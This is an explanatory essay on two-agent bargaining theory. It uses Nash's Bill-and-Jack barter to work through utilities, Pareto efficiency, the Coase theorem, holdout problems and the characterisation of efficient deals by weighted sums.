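# Bargaining between two agents with conflicting values: why the deal should be Pareto-efficient, and how much else can be predicted

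## What are two agents with conflicting values bargaining over?

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two agents could both gain by agreeing on what each will do, but disagree about which agreement is best. For example, an employer and a union both lose from a strike but want different wages, and two countries both gain from trade but want different tariffs. The modern theory begins with the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which represents all such cases in a single geometrical picture. Most negotiations have both an "efficiency" aspect, the search for arrangements that suit both sides better, and a "distributional" aspect, in which more for one side means less for the other. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956).

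The agents may be people, firms or states, and their values need not be selfish. If one person wants a sum of money to go to a hospital and another wants it to go to a forest, they face the same problem as two people who each want it for themselves. The theory requires only that each agent has preferences about what happens and that their preferences differ.

### Bill and Jack

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and have no money, so they can only barter. Each man places a value on each good.

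| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

For simplicity, Nash assumes that a set of goods is worth the sum of what each good is worth separately, so a bat is worth as much without a ball as with one. Bill and Jack both know every value in the table.

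The entries are utilities, numbers that represent how much an agent values each outcome. They have to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes, because an agent's preferences over gambles give the numbers their meaning. If the pen is worth 10 to Bill and the knife 6, he is indifferent between getting the knife for certain and having a 60 percent chance of getting the pen, with nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose you like Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up your scale. You can write the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff as 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well as 1, 4 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so only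 ratios of differences are meaningful. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

One agent's units therefore cannot be compared directly with the other's. Two people may make the same choices among holidays and lotteries even though the options range from torment to bliss for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. So we cannot conclude from the book's 4 in Jack's column and 2 in Bill's that Jack wants it more than Bill does. We could multiply every number in Jack's column by ten and it would still represent the same preferences. Comparisons within a column are meaningful. The book is worth four pens to Jack and a fifth of a pen to Bill, and that difference is enough for a trade.

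### Policies and the prisoner's dilemma

The two agents bargain over policies. A policy is a complete plan of what one agent will do in every situation it may face. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who in 1928 reduced games with many successive moves to games in which the players each choose one such plan, simultaneously, at the start (Roger Myerson, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, 2009). A policy pair is one policy for each agent, and a deal is an agreement on a policy pair.

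In the barter, a policy is a choice of which goods to hand over. Bill has five goods and so 32 policies, from giving nothing to giving everything. Jack has four goods and so 16 policies. That makes 512 policy pairs. Leaving out the pairs in which either of them gives nothing reduces the total to 465, the number Fritz Helmedag (2018) counts in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*.

Suppose first that there is no deal and each agent chooses alone. Bill gets whatever Jack hands over, regardless of what Bill does himself, and he loses the value of every good he gives away. Keeping everything is therefore Bill's best policy against each of Jack's 16 policies, and by the same reasoning it is Jack's best policy against each of Bill's 32. So both keep everything, which leaves Bill with goods worth 12 to him and Jack with goods worth 6 to him. Since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, we can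 set each agent's zero at this outcome and count only gains from it, listing Bill's first and Jack's second. The outcome in which both keep everything then has the value (0, 0).

Both could do better. The choice about the book and the pen alone is enough to show it:

| | Jack keeps the pen | Jack hands over the pen |
|---|---|---|
| Bill keeps the book | (0, 0) | (10, −1) |
| Bill hands over the book | (−2, 4) | (8, 3) |

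In either column Bill gains 2 more by keeping the book, and in either row Jack gains 1 more by keeping the pen. But if both keep what they have, they end at (0, 0), when a swap would have given them (8, 3).

This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole; if neither does, both get a token sentence. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also describes a barter much like Bill and Jack's, in which two people each own a cap of the colour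 the other prefers, and concludes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome or avoid the dilemma. The dilemma depends only on how each agent ranks the four outcomes, so it does not require comparing the agents' utilities, and changing the units of either agent's utility does not affect it.

Bargaining theory ordinarily assumes that agents can make binding deals, which the prisoners cannot. The pair (0, 0) is then what the agents get if they fail to reach a deal, called the no-deal point (the "disagreement point" in the literature). In the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Özgür Kıbrıs (2008) stresses that this point differs from all the others because either agent can bring it about alone by refusing, while a deal requires the consent of both. In Kıbrıs's example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, either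 side can walk away, in which case the old tariffs stay and the country remains outside the union.

### The feasible set

Each of the 512 policy pairs gives a pair of gains, which can be plotted as a point with Bill's gain on one axis and Jack's on the other. Since the goods are indivisible, there are gaps between the points, which lotteries fill. If Bill gives the book, whip and bat for the pen, toy and knife, the gains are (14, 4). If he adds the ball, they are (12, 5). If the two instead agree on everything except the ball and toss a coin for it, Bill's expected gain is 13 and Jack's is 4.5, halfway between the two swaps. With a biased coin, they can reach any other point on the straight line between the swaps.

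The same is true of any two points. The feasible set is all the pairs of utilities that the agents can reach with a policy pair or a lottery over policy pairs, so it is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Kıbrıs explains that this assumes the agents can agree on a lottery, and that each of them values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who toss a coin to decide between the park and the movies.

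Tossing one coin together generally matters, because if each member of the couple tossed a separate coin, they would end up in different places half the time. The Stanford entry on the prisoner's dilemma notes that players in a game who randomise privately may be unable to reach outcomes that they could reach with a shared device. Bill and Jack don't have this problem, because the amount each gains or loses when a good changes hands does not depend on which other goods change hands.

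The feasible set and the no-deal point leave out what is being traded, whether books or whips. The theory therefore treats two negotiations with the same set and the same point as the same problem, even if they have little in common physically. Critics have long objected to this, and an arbitrator might care whether the parties are dividing toys or medicine. But the simplification allows one theory to cover wages, tariffs and barter.

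### Efficient deals and the bargaining range

A deal is Pareto-efficient when no feasible deal is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change that helps at least one agent and harms neither is called a Pareto improvement. If Bill and Jack exchanged everything they own, Bill would gain 10 and Jack 4. This is better for both than no deal, but it is not efficient, because the swap worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack is better still for both.

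An improvement may also help only one of them. *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange* (Pia Weiß and Fritz Helmedag, 2007) lists a swap in which Bill keeps only the ball, gives Jack his other four goods and receives the pen. Bill gains 0 and Jack gains 8. If Bill keeps the box and gives the ball instead, Jack still gains 8 because he values the two equally, but Bill gains 2 because the box is worth 2 more to him than the ball. The first swap was therefore inefficient, even though no change to it could have raised Jack's gain without a loss to Bill.

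A deal can be efficient without having the largest total gain. Helmedag calls the swap worth (12, 5), which Nash recommends, Pareto-inferior because its gains add up to 17, while those of the swap worth (14, 4) add up to 18. But Jack loses 1 in moving from the first to the second, so the move is not a Pareto improvement, and both swaps are efficient. The totals also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If Jack's utilities are measured in a unit a third of the size, the gains become (12, 15) and (14, 12), and Nash's swap has the larger total. Comparing totals would make sense if Bill and Jack had money and valued it in proportion to the amount. Bill could then take the swap worth (14, 4) and pay Jack 1.5, leaving them at (12.5, 5.5), which is better for both than (12, 5). Even with money, a larger total helps both sides only if the payment is actually made. In the example in the post *Positive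 sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* (2026), one person gains $5 and another loses $2, which leaves the second worse off.

The set of all Pareto-efficient utility pairs, called the frontier, forms the upper right-hand edge of the feasible set. An outcome on the frontier may be unfair, and one of the agents may reject it. If Jack hands over everything and gets nothing, Bill gains 22 units of utility and Jack loses 6. This is efficient because anything better for Jack would make Bill worse off, but Jack would refuse it, which he can do by keeping his goods.

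The bargaining range is the part of the frontier left after such refusals, where neither agent does worse than at the no-deal point. At Bill's end of the range, Bill gives only the book and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 18 and Jack gains nothing. At Jack's end, Bill gives all five goods and receives the pen for certain, and a coin toss determines whether Jack adds the toy. The gains to Bill and Jack are (2, 8) with the toy and (−2, 9) without it, for an average of (0, 8.5). Bill may end up worse off than with no deal, but the range is defined by expected gains, and Bill's is zero.

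### Pure and partial conflict

Some pairs of agents have nothing to bargain over, because every gain to one is a loss to the other. This is usually called a zero-sum game, but the name is misleading, as Abram Demski argues in *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* (2020). In matching pennies, Alice wins if two coins show the same face and Bob wins if they differ. One can write the payoffs so that they always add up to zero, but multiplying Alice's by 100 changes neither her preferences nor the game, and the sum then depends on who wins. Demski instead defines a situation as completely adversarial if no possible outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other.

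This condition is very demanding once lotteries are allowed. If three outcomes did not lie on one straight line, lotteries over them would fill a triangle, and from any point inside it, a move up and to the right would make both agents better off. So in pure conflict, all outcomes must lie on a single line that slopes downward. Game theorists had long asserted a version of this for games in which each player randomises separately. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved it by showing that every strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game with the payoffs written on other scales. If the line slopes upward instead, the two agents have the same preferences and nothing to dispute.

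If Jack valued every good in the table at half of what Bill does, the two would be in pure conflict. Whenever Bill gained 6 from an exchange, Jack would lose 3, and no exchange or lottery would help both. They would have nothing to trade because they would agree on the relative worth of all nine goods. In the real table they disagree about relative worth, so they can both gain from trade, and their conflicting values also lead them to quarrel over those gains.

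That makes the conflict partial, and the interests Bill and Jack share are hard to separate from those that conflict. In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls a former British defence minister who had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had thought they were separable until he read the book. Bill and Jack both want to get from (0, 0) to the frontier, but they have to settle on a particular point on it, and they have opposite preferences between any two points. Both would accept any deal inside the range rather than none, so whichever deal they make, at least one of them would have settled for less, and the other knows it. At (12, 5), Jack can tell that Bill would still have traded for a gain of 6, and Bill can tell that Jack would still have traded for a gain of 4.

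## Why should they settle on an efficient pair of policies?

### The replacement argument

Suppose Bill and Jack are about to agree on an inefficient deal. By the definition of efficiency, some other feasible deal is better for one of them, say Bill, and no worse for Jack. Bill therefore has a reason to propose it, and Jack loses nothing by accepting. If the second deal is also inefficient, they can replace it in the same way, and they run out of replacements only when they reach the frontier.

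Bill and Jack might start by swapping the book for the pen, which gives them gains of (8, 3). Adding the whip in exchange for the toy gives Bill 2 more and Jack 1 more, bringing their gains to (10, 4). Adding the ball and the bat in exchange for the knife gives them the same increases again, bringing their gains to (12, 5).

From there, no further exchange helps one of them without hurting the other. Every good Jack holds is worth at most twice as much to Bill as to Jack, while every good Bill holds is worth at least three times as much to Bill as to Jack. If Jack hands over goods worth 1 to him, Bill gains at most 2. To make up Jack's loss, Bill has to hand over goods worth at least 1 to Jack, and so loses at least 3. The same holds on average, so a lottery over exchanges would not help either.

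Endriss and colleagues (2011) proved in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* that the method works for any finite number of agents and goods. Each replacement raises the sum of the agents' utilities, because somebody gains and nobody loses, so the agents can never return to a deal they have left. There are only finitely many ways to divide the goods, so the replacements must eventually stop. They cannot stop at an inefficient deal, because another replacement would then be available. The agents therefore reach an efficient deal whichever replacements they make along the way.

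Early choices affect where on the frontier the two agents finish. At (10, 4), Bill could propose trading just the bat for the knife, which would take them to (14, 4) instead of (12, 5).

Jack gains nothing from exchanging the knife for the bat, but the proof requires him to accept. The proof would fail if every agent insisted on gaining from every replacement, as Endriss and colleagues point out. In practice, Bill can usually offer a little extra. If he adds a 1 percent chance of the ball, the expected gains are (13.98, 4.01), which both prefer to (10, 4).

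The argument is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, with both having to agree to any change in the wage or the amount of labour. If they started from a contract chosen at random, both would usually welcome some small change to it. Edgeworth reasoned that they would keep changing the contract as long as one gained and the other did not lose. He called a contract a "settlement" if the parties cannot all agree to vary it. According to HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, a settlement is what we now call a Pareto-optimal contract.

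Nash made efficiency an axiom instead of deriving it from a series of offers. He required that no other deal be strictly better for both agents than the solution, and justified this only by each agent's wish to get as much utility as possible. This is slightly weaker than Pareto efficiency, because it allows a deal that could be improved for one agent without making the other worse off. Later writers often start from a similar premise. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as two nations, who build a machine together and must choose its policy, and assumes that they will look for a Pareto-optimal one.

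### What has to be true for the argument to work

Somebody has to be able to propose the better deal, and the two prisoners can't because they are in separate cells. Edgeworth assumed that traders could communicate freely, as if they were all in one place or had telephones.

Each agent also has to know, or be able to find out, what the other values. Nash assumed that each has full knowledge of the other's preferences. If Bill did not know how much Jack likes the book, he might never offer it, and Jack could exploit Bill's ignorance by pretending not to care. Endriss and colleagues warn that agents may understate their interest in a deal to get better terms. Their theorems hold only if such tactics do not block deals that would benefit everyone. Critch calls it critical that the parties know each other's beliefs, because otherwise they would keep revising their own as they watched each other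 bargain.

Next, they have to find the better deal. Bill and Jack have only 512 policy pairs to search, but the number doubles with each extra good, and with thirty goods it would exceed a billion. Simple search methods can fail. If Bill and Jack considered only one-for-one swaps that benefited both of them, they would get stuck at (10, 4), because Jack would then value every good he holds at 2 or more and every good Bill holds at 2 or less.

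Endriss and colleagues prove that almost any exchange, however complicated, can be the only mutually beneficial one if the agents have suitable preferences. In one example, a seller values two goods at 7 together, but at only 2 and 3 separately. A buyer values them at 8 together and at 3 each. The seller would lose at least 4 by giving up one good alone, which would be worth only 3 to the buyer, but both would gain if the buyer paid 7.5 for the pair. When the agents have plenty of money and the values of the goods add up, as they do for Bill and Jack, selling one good at a time is enough to reach an efficient allocation.

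Negotiating an improvement has to take less time and effort than the improvement is worth to each agent. The last exchange, from (10, 4) to (12, 5), is worth 1 to Jack. If arranging it took an afternoon that Jack valued at 2, he would rather stop at (10, 4).

Both agents must then keep their promises, or they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Courts solve this problem for most commercial deals. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study another solution, in which each agent acts through a computer program that takes the other agent's program as input. One such program, which dates from 1984, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Bill and Jack both use it, they swap the book for the pen and gain (8, 3). If Bill uses any other program, Jack's program keeps the pen, and Bill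 gains at most 0. Neither can do better by changing programs, so they need no court. Countries could do something similar in climate negotiations by passing laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws.

But a deal can also be too binding. If Bill and Jack had signed an unalterable contract for the swap worth (8, 3), they could not have gone on to (10, 4). So the argument requires a deal that neither can escape alone but both can change together, like an ordinary contract.

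### The Coase theorem

The best-known application of this reasoning is to property rights. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) considers a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and destroy crops that sell for $1 a ton. The first steer destroys 1 ton a year, the second another 2 tons, and the third another 3. Economists in the tradition of Arthur Pigou would have made the rancher pay for the damage, because a rancher who did not pay would seem likely to keep too many cattle.

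Suppose the third steer is worth $2 a year to the rancher. If the rancher has to pay for the $3 of damage it does, the steer is not worth keeping. If the rancher does not have to pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the steer, and any payment between $2 and $3 makes both of them better off. The rancher therefore gives up the steer under either rule, and would keep it under either rule if it were worth $4. Coase explains that the $3 is a cost of keeping the steer under both rules, because turning down a payment of $3 costs the rancher as much as making one.

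The law still affects who ends up richer, and so does skill in bargaining. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and the rancher has to pay for $3 of damage to it. The farmer would agree not to plant for any payment above $2, and the rancher would offer anything below $3. Not planting leaves them $1 better off in total. According to Coase, the size of the payment depends on how shrewdly they bargain.

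Coase did not present this as a theorem. George Stigler named it in a 1966 textbook, and economists have since produced dozens of versions, many of which contradict each other. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims. The first is that rational agents with no transaction costs will use resources efficiently, whoever starts with the rights. The second is that they will also use them in the same way, whoever starts with the rights. The second claim requires further assumptions, roughly that an agent's wealth does not affect what it wants or how much it can bid. Without such assumptions, different initial rights can lead to different efficient outcomes, as *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) also notes.

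For example, suppose that a poor resident would want $1,000 to put up with a factory's smoke but could afford only $100 to stop it, and that stopping it would cost the factory $500. If the resident has a right to clean air, the factory will offer at most $500 for permission to pollute, so the air stays clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the resident can offer at most $100 to stop it, so the smoke continues. Both outcomes are efficient, but the resident is much better off with clean air.

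Economists have also disagreed about whether the efficiency claim is true. If transaction costs include only expenses such as lawyers' fees, the claim is false, because people who can bargain for free may still bluff and fail to agree. If transaction costs include anything that prevents a deal, the claim is true by definition. Medema counts every cost of transacting, including the cost of getting information, so when costs are zero, everybody knows everything about everybody else. He argues that agents would then correct any inefficiency at once, so the claim holds. He grants that no real policy problem meets these conditions and treats the claim as a benchmark.

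But full knowledge may not be enough. One of the versions that Medema collects, by Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), assumes perfect knowledge and zero transaction costs, but also that agents will strike mutually advantageous bargains when transactions are free, which is very close to assuming the conclusion. Some economists instead treat the costs of bargaining like any other costs. On this view, which Coase accepted, agents stop bargaining only when continuing would cost more than it gained, so the outcome is always efficient. Even a ruinous strike would then count as efficient, and the theorem would be useless for predicting which deals people will make.

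### Rational agents can still miss the frontier

Efficiency is a property of a pair of policies, and each agent chooses only one of them. Talking and binding promises remove the prisoner's dilemma, but each agent still decides alone how much to demand and when to give in, and these decisions may together lead to an inefficient outcome.

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two people who want to meet and let their AI assistants choose one of three time slots. If the assistants choose different slots, the people don't meet and both get a payoff of 0.

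| Both assistants choose | Worth to person 1 | Worth to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each assistant is again a program that receives the other's code. Person 1 thinks that person 2 has probably chosen a program that gives way to an assistant that always insists on Slot 1, and otherwise insists on Slot 2. Against such a program, always insisting on Slot 1 yields 3, while settling for Slot 2 yields 1. But person 2's assistant might never give way, in which case insisting yields 0 and settling still yields 1. Person 1 should therefore insist if they think the chance that the other assistant will give way is above one third. If person 2 reasons in the same way about Slot 2, both assistants insist and the meeting falls through, which is the worst possible outcome even though each person chose the best option given their beliefs.

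Bargaining can be inefficient even when both sides' beliefs are correct. In *Efficiency in Negotiation*, Lee and Sabourian (2005) discuss a union and a firm that take turns proposing a wage, where the union can strike after each rejection. Even if both know everything relevant and correctly predict each other's behaviour, in some equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own) they agree only after a long delay, or never. Each side puts up with the delay because it expects worse terms if it gives in early. A simpler game, in which both sides name their demands at once and get nothing if the demands are incompatible, also has inefficient equilibria.

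There are also many efficient equilibria. Lee and Sabourian ask which equilibria would survive if each side preferred the simpler of two equally good strategies. If taking part in the negotiation is free and both sides are patient, only outcomes that are at least nearly efficient survive in the long run. If both sides have to pay even a tiny fee to take part in each round, only permanent disagreement survives. A side that has paid its fee cannot get it back, so the other side has no reason to cover it in its offer, and a side that foresees this will not pay. The published version, *Coase theorem, complexity and transaction costs* (Lee and Sabourian, 2007), concludes that the Coase theorem holds in such negotiations if and only if there are no transaction costs. This conclusion depends heavily on the preference for simplicity, because without it immediate agreement is also a possible equilibrium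 when the fee is small.

### Holding out and renegotiating

In many of these cases, the faulty step is the claim that the other agent has no reason to refuse. Suppose that Bill and Jack have reached (10, 4), and Bill offers the bat for the knife, which would take them to (14, 4). Jack loses nothing by accepting, compared with staying at (10, 4). But if he refuses, Bill might add the ball to his offer, which would take them to (12, 5). Bill will not add the ball once they have reached (14, 4), so Jack has a reason to refuse. Bill may likewise turn down (12, 5) in the hope of getting (14, 4). While each waits for the other, they remain at (10, 4), which is worse for both than (12, 5).

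Edgeworth's account of bargaining leaves out this tactic. Under his rules, as HET Website explains, Friday may not reject a contract just because he hopes for a better one. He has nobody else to trade with, so Crusoe would not believe the refusal. In real bargaining, people often refuse good offers and get better ones. Edgeworth called deadlock the "characteristic evil" of bargains between two isolated parties.

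One remedy is for Bill and Jack to sign the deal they have and go on negotiating. If they sign (10, 4), they keep those gains even if the later talks fail. But signing moves the no-deal point from (0, 0) to (10, 4), so Bill will no longer accept less than 10, nor Jack less than 4. The most Jack can hope for then falls from 8.5 to about 5.7, and the most Bill can hope for falls from 18 to 14. If Jack was hoping for (6, 7), in which Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat for only the pen and the toy, he would be wise not to sign.

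Some improvements do not weaken anyone's position in this way. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties about to fight a war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each wins the territory with the same probability as in the war. If they agree on the odds, neither gives up any advantage, and both avoid the destruction.

The same idea can help the two assistants. Each program works out what would happen if both insisted on their original demands. If the result would be inefficient and both programs specify the same improvement on it, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they carry out the original demands. For instance, both might replace any clash with Slot 3, which is worth 1 to each person. An assistant loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate in this way, as long as the other side does not respond by becoming tougher.

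The two people may still disagree about which improvement to specify, so in a more flexible version each program lists several acceptable outcomes, and its list can depend on the other program's list. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent does at least as well by accepting improvements up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. If both do so, each is sure of at least that much. For the meeting, this is 1 each, which is better than 0 but still inefficient, since tossing a coin between Slot 1 and Slot 2 would give each an average of 2.

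The guarantee goes no further because each agent may have an incentive to hold out. If person 1's program also listed the coin toss, person 2 would have a reason to take Slot 1 off their own list, since the coin toss is worth 2 to them and Slot 1 only 1. Person 1 might therefore leave out the coin toss in the hope of getting Slot 1. Listing Slot 3 does not carry this risk, because it is worth no more to person 2 than Slot 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that in every game with this kind of conflict, agents with certain beliefs would get no more than the guaranteed amounts, even if they could renegotiate repeatedly.

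For Bill and Jack, the guarantee is worth nothing, because each of them gains 0 at the other's end of the bargaining range.

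## What do all efficient deals have in common, and how many are there?

Bill and Jack could find any efficient deal by fixing an exchange rate between their utilities and giving each good to the man for whom it counts more at that rate. At a rate of 2.5, for instance, one unit of Jack's utility counts as much as 2.5 units of Bill's. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so Jack gets it, because his 1 unit counts as 2.5. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so Bill gets it, because Jack's 2 units count as only 5. Treating the other seven goods the same way leads to the swap worth (12, 5).

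This swap maximises a weighted sum of the two men's utilities, with a weight of 1 on Bill's and 2.5 on Jack's. The exchange rate is Jack's weight divided by Bill's. If the agents can use lotteries, every efficient deal maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

### The supporting line

The proof needs only a picture of the feasible set, with Bill's gain on the horizontal axis and Jack's on the vertical axis. The region above and to the right of an efficient deal, such as (12, 5), contains every point that would be better for both men. No point in this region is feasible, because otherwise the deal would not be efficient. The region and the feasible set are both convex, and a straight line can always be drawn between two convex regions that do not overlap. This line passes through (12, 5), where the regions meet. It cannot slope upward, because it would then cut into the region of better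 points. So it slopes downward or, in the extreme cases, is vertical or horizontal.

Along a downward-sloping line, Bill loses a fixed amount for each unit Jack gains. If that amount is 2.5, then Bill's gain plus 2.5 times Jack's is the same everywhere on the line, higher above it and lower below it. The line passes through (12, 5), and every feasible deal lies on or below it, so no feasible deal has a larger sum than (12, 5). The sum there is 24.5, compared with 24 at (14, 4) and 23.5 at (6, 7).

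The converse is easier to prove. If both weights are positive, any deal that maximises the weighted sum is efficient, because a change that helped one agent without hurting the other would increase the sum.

Lotteries matter because they make the feasible set convex. Suppose Bill adds the box to the swap worth (12, 5), which changes the gains to (8, 6). No other exchange of whole goods gives Jack at least 6 and Bill more than 8, so without lotteries this deal would be efficient. But it maximises no weighted sum, because its sum is larger than that of (12, 5) only at rates above 4, and larger than that of (6, 7) only at rates below 2. With lotteries the deal is not efficient, because tossing a coin between (12, 5) and (6, 7) gives the men (9, 6) on average.

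### When one weight is zero

If the line is vertical, Jack's weight is zero and the sum is Bill's utility. A deal that maximises this sum may be inefficient. Suppose Bill also owned a photograph worth nothing to him and 3 to Jack. Bill's utility would be highest if he had all nine goods, whoever had the photograph, but the deal would be efficient only if Jack had it.

Requiring every weight to be positive would exclude such waste, but it can also exclude efficient deals. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, give an example with one unit each of two divisible goods. The first agent's utility is the amount it has of good 1. The second agent's utility is the square root of its amount of good 1, plus its amount of good 2. Giving all of good 1 to the first agent and all of good 2 to the second is efficient. From there, transferring a hundredth of good 1 would lower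 the first agent's utility by 0.01 and raise the second's by 0.1. Transferring a ten-thousandth would lower the first's by 0.0001 and raise the second's by 0.01, a gain a hundred times the loss. This ratio keeps growing as the transfer shrinks, so for any positive weight on the second agent's utility, a small enough transfer would increase the weighted sum. This efficient deal therefore maximises a weighted sum only if the second agent's weight is zero.

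Che and colleagues prove that a procedure with more than one step identifies exactly the efficient deals. Two agents need at most two steps: maximise a weighted sum in which one weight may be zero, then choose among the deals that tie by maximising a sum in which both weights are positive. They also show that one step with positive weights is enough when the feasible set is a polygon. This is always the case when the agents have finitely many policies, so one step is enough for Bill and Jack. Critch states the theorem with zero weights allowed, which is correct because Critch's paper uses the same weaker definition of efficiency as Nash.

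### Both agents have to use the same rate

A deal consists of two policies, one carried out by each man. In the barter, the effect of handing over the book does not depend on whether Jack hands over the pen. The weighted sum therefore splits into a part that depends only on Bill's policy and a part that depends only on Jack's. If both men use a rate of 2.5, Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack hands over the pen, toy and knife. Together they maximise the whole sum.

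If they use different rates, the result is usually inefficient. Suppose they swap the book for the pen, a deal worth (8, 3). Bill gives up only the book, as he would at a rate between 0.5 and 1, while Jack gives up only the pen, as he would at a rate between 4 and 10. Bill keeps the whip, which would go to Jack at Jack's rate, and Jack keeps the toy, which would go to Bill at Bill's rate, so both would gain by trading the whip for the toy. The extreme case is no deal at all, where Bill acts on a rate below 0.5 and Jack on a rate above 10.

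Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a general version for agents whose contributions add up in this way. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility equals the total amount that the two spend on her goals. If either of them spends s units on Bob's goals, that adds the square root of 2s to Bob's utility, so each person's spending on Bob has diminishing returns. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If they instead spend 2.5 units each on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice still gets 10 and Bob gets about 4.5. Bob gains because the first 2.5 units that Alice spends on his goals add more to his utility than the last 2.5 that he was spending on them himself.

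When each agent's options form a smooth curve, as they do here, any difference in weights leaves some gain unrealised. At a corner, the weights can differ somewhat without losing any gain. If Bill used a rate of 2.2 and Jack one of 2.8, they would still arrive at (12, 5).

When the effects of the two policies do not add up, the agents have to agree on the policy pair itself, because using the same rate is not enough. In the example of two people choosing a time to meet, Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. With equal weights, both slots have a sum of 4, so one assistant might pick Slot 1 and the other Slot 2, and the meeting would fall through even though both used the same weights.

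### The frontier of the barter

We can use the exchange rate to find all the efficient deals between Bill and Jack. A good goes to Jack when its value to him, multiplied by the rate, is greater than its value to Bill, so the cut-off rate for each good is Bill's value divided by Jack's. For the knife, this is 6 divided by 2, or 3. As the rate rises from near zero, where Bill gets everything, the goods pass to Jack in the following order.

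| When the rate passes | Jack also gets | Gains to Bill and Jack are then |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | nothing | (22, −6) |
| 0.5 | book | (20, −2) |
| 1 | whip, bat, hat | (14, 4) |
| 2 | ball | (12, 5) |
| 3 | knife | (6, 7) |
| 4 | box, toy | (−2, 9) |
| 10 | pen | (−12, 10) |

These seven points are the corners of the frontier, and straight edges connect them. On the edge between (14, 4) and (12, 5), the men hold a lottery for the ball, and Bill loses 2 units for each unit that Jack gains. On the next edge they hold a lottery for the knife, and Bill loses 3. Bill's loss per unit keeps rising because Jack first gets the goods for which that loss is smallest.

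The bargaining range runs from (18, 0), on the edge where the rate is 1, through (14, 4), (12, 5) and (6, 7) to (0, 8.5), on the edge where the rate is 4. So every deal in the range has a rate between 1 and 4, and Jack gets the book and Bill gets the pen.

Without counting lotteries, 15 of the 512 policy pairs are efficient. Eleven of these are in the bargaining range, but they yield only six different pairs of gains, because some goods are interchangeable. For example, if Jack has the book and any one of the whip, the bat and the hat, Bill gains 18 and Jack gains 0. With lotteries, there are infinitely many efficient deals. Efficiency rules out almost all of the ways to exchange the goods, but Bill's gain can still be anywhere from 0 to 18.

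A rate alone may not determine a single deal, or guarantee one that both men would accept. At a rate of 1, every point from (20, −2) to (14, 4) has the same weighted sum, and Jack would refuse some of them. Critch notes this problem and suggests changing the utilities very slightly to make the frontier curved. Each rate would then pick out a single point, though that point might still be worse for one agent than no deal.

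### The weights describe a deal but do not explain it

An observer who sees the swap worth (12, 5) can infer a rate between 2 and 3, but Bill and Jack need not have had any rate in mind. It would be circular to say that Jack got the ball because his weight was high, when the only evidence for his weight is that he got the ball. If Bill had bargained harder and kept the ball, the observer would have inferred a rate between 1 and 2 instead.

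The rate also depends on the units we use for utility. If we multiplied all of Jack's utilities by 3, every cut-off would fall to a third and a rate of 2.5 would become 0.83, but the same goods would go to the same men. So a rate above 1 does not mean that the deal favours Jack, or that Jack matters more.

Treutlein argues that fixing the weights in advance can leave an agent worse off than with no deal. One such method scales both agents' utilities to have the same variance across the possible outcomes, then maximizes their sum. In one example, the possible outcomes are (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). The variances are already equal, so the method selects (−1, 3). Without a deal the agents would get (0, 0), so the first agent would refuse.

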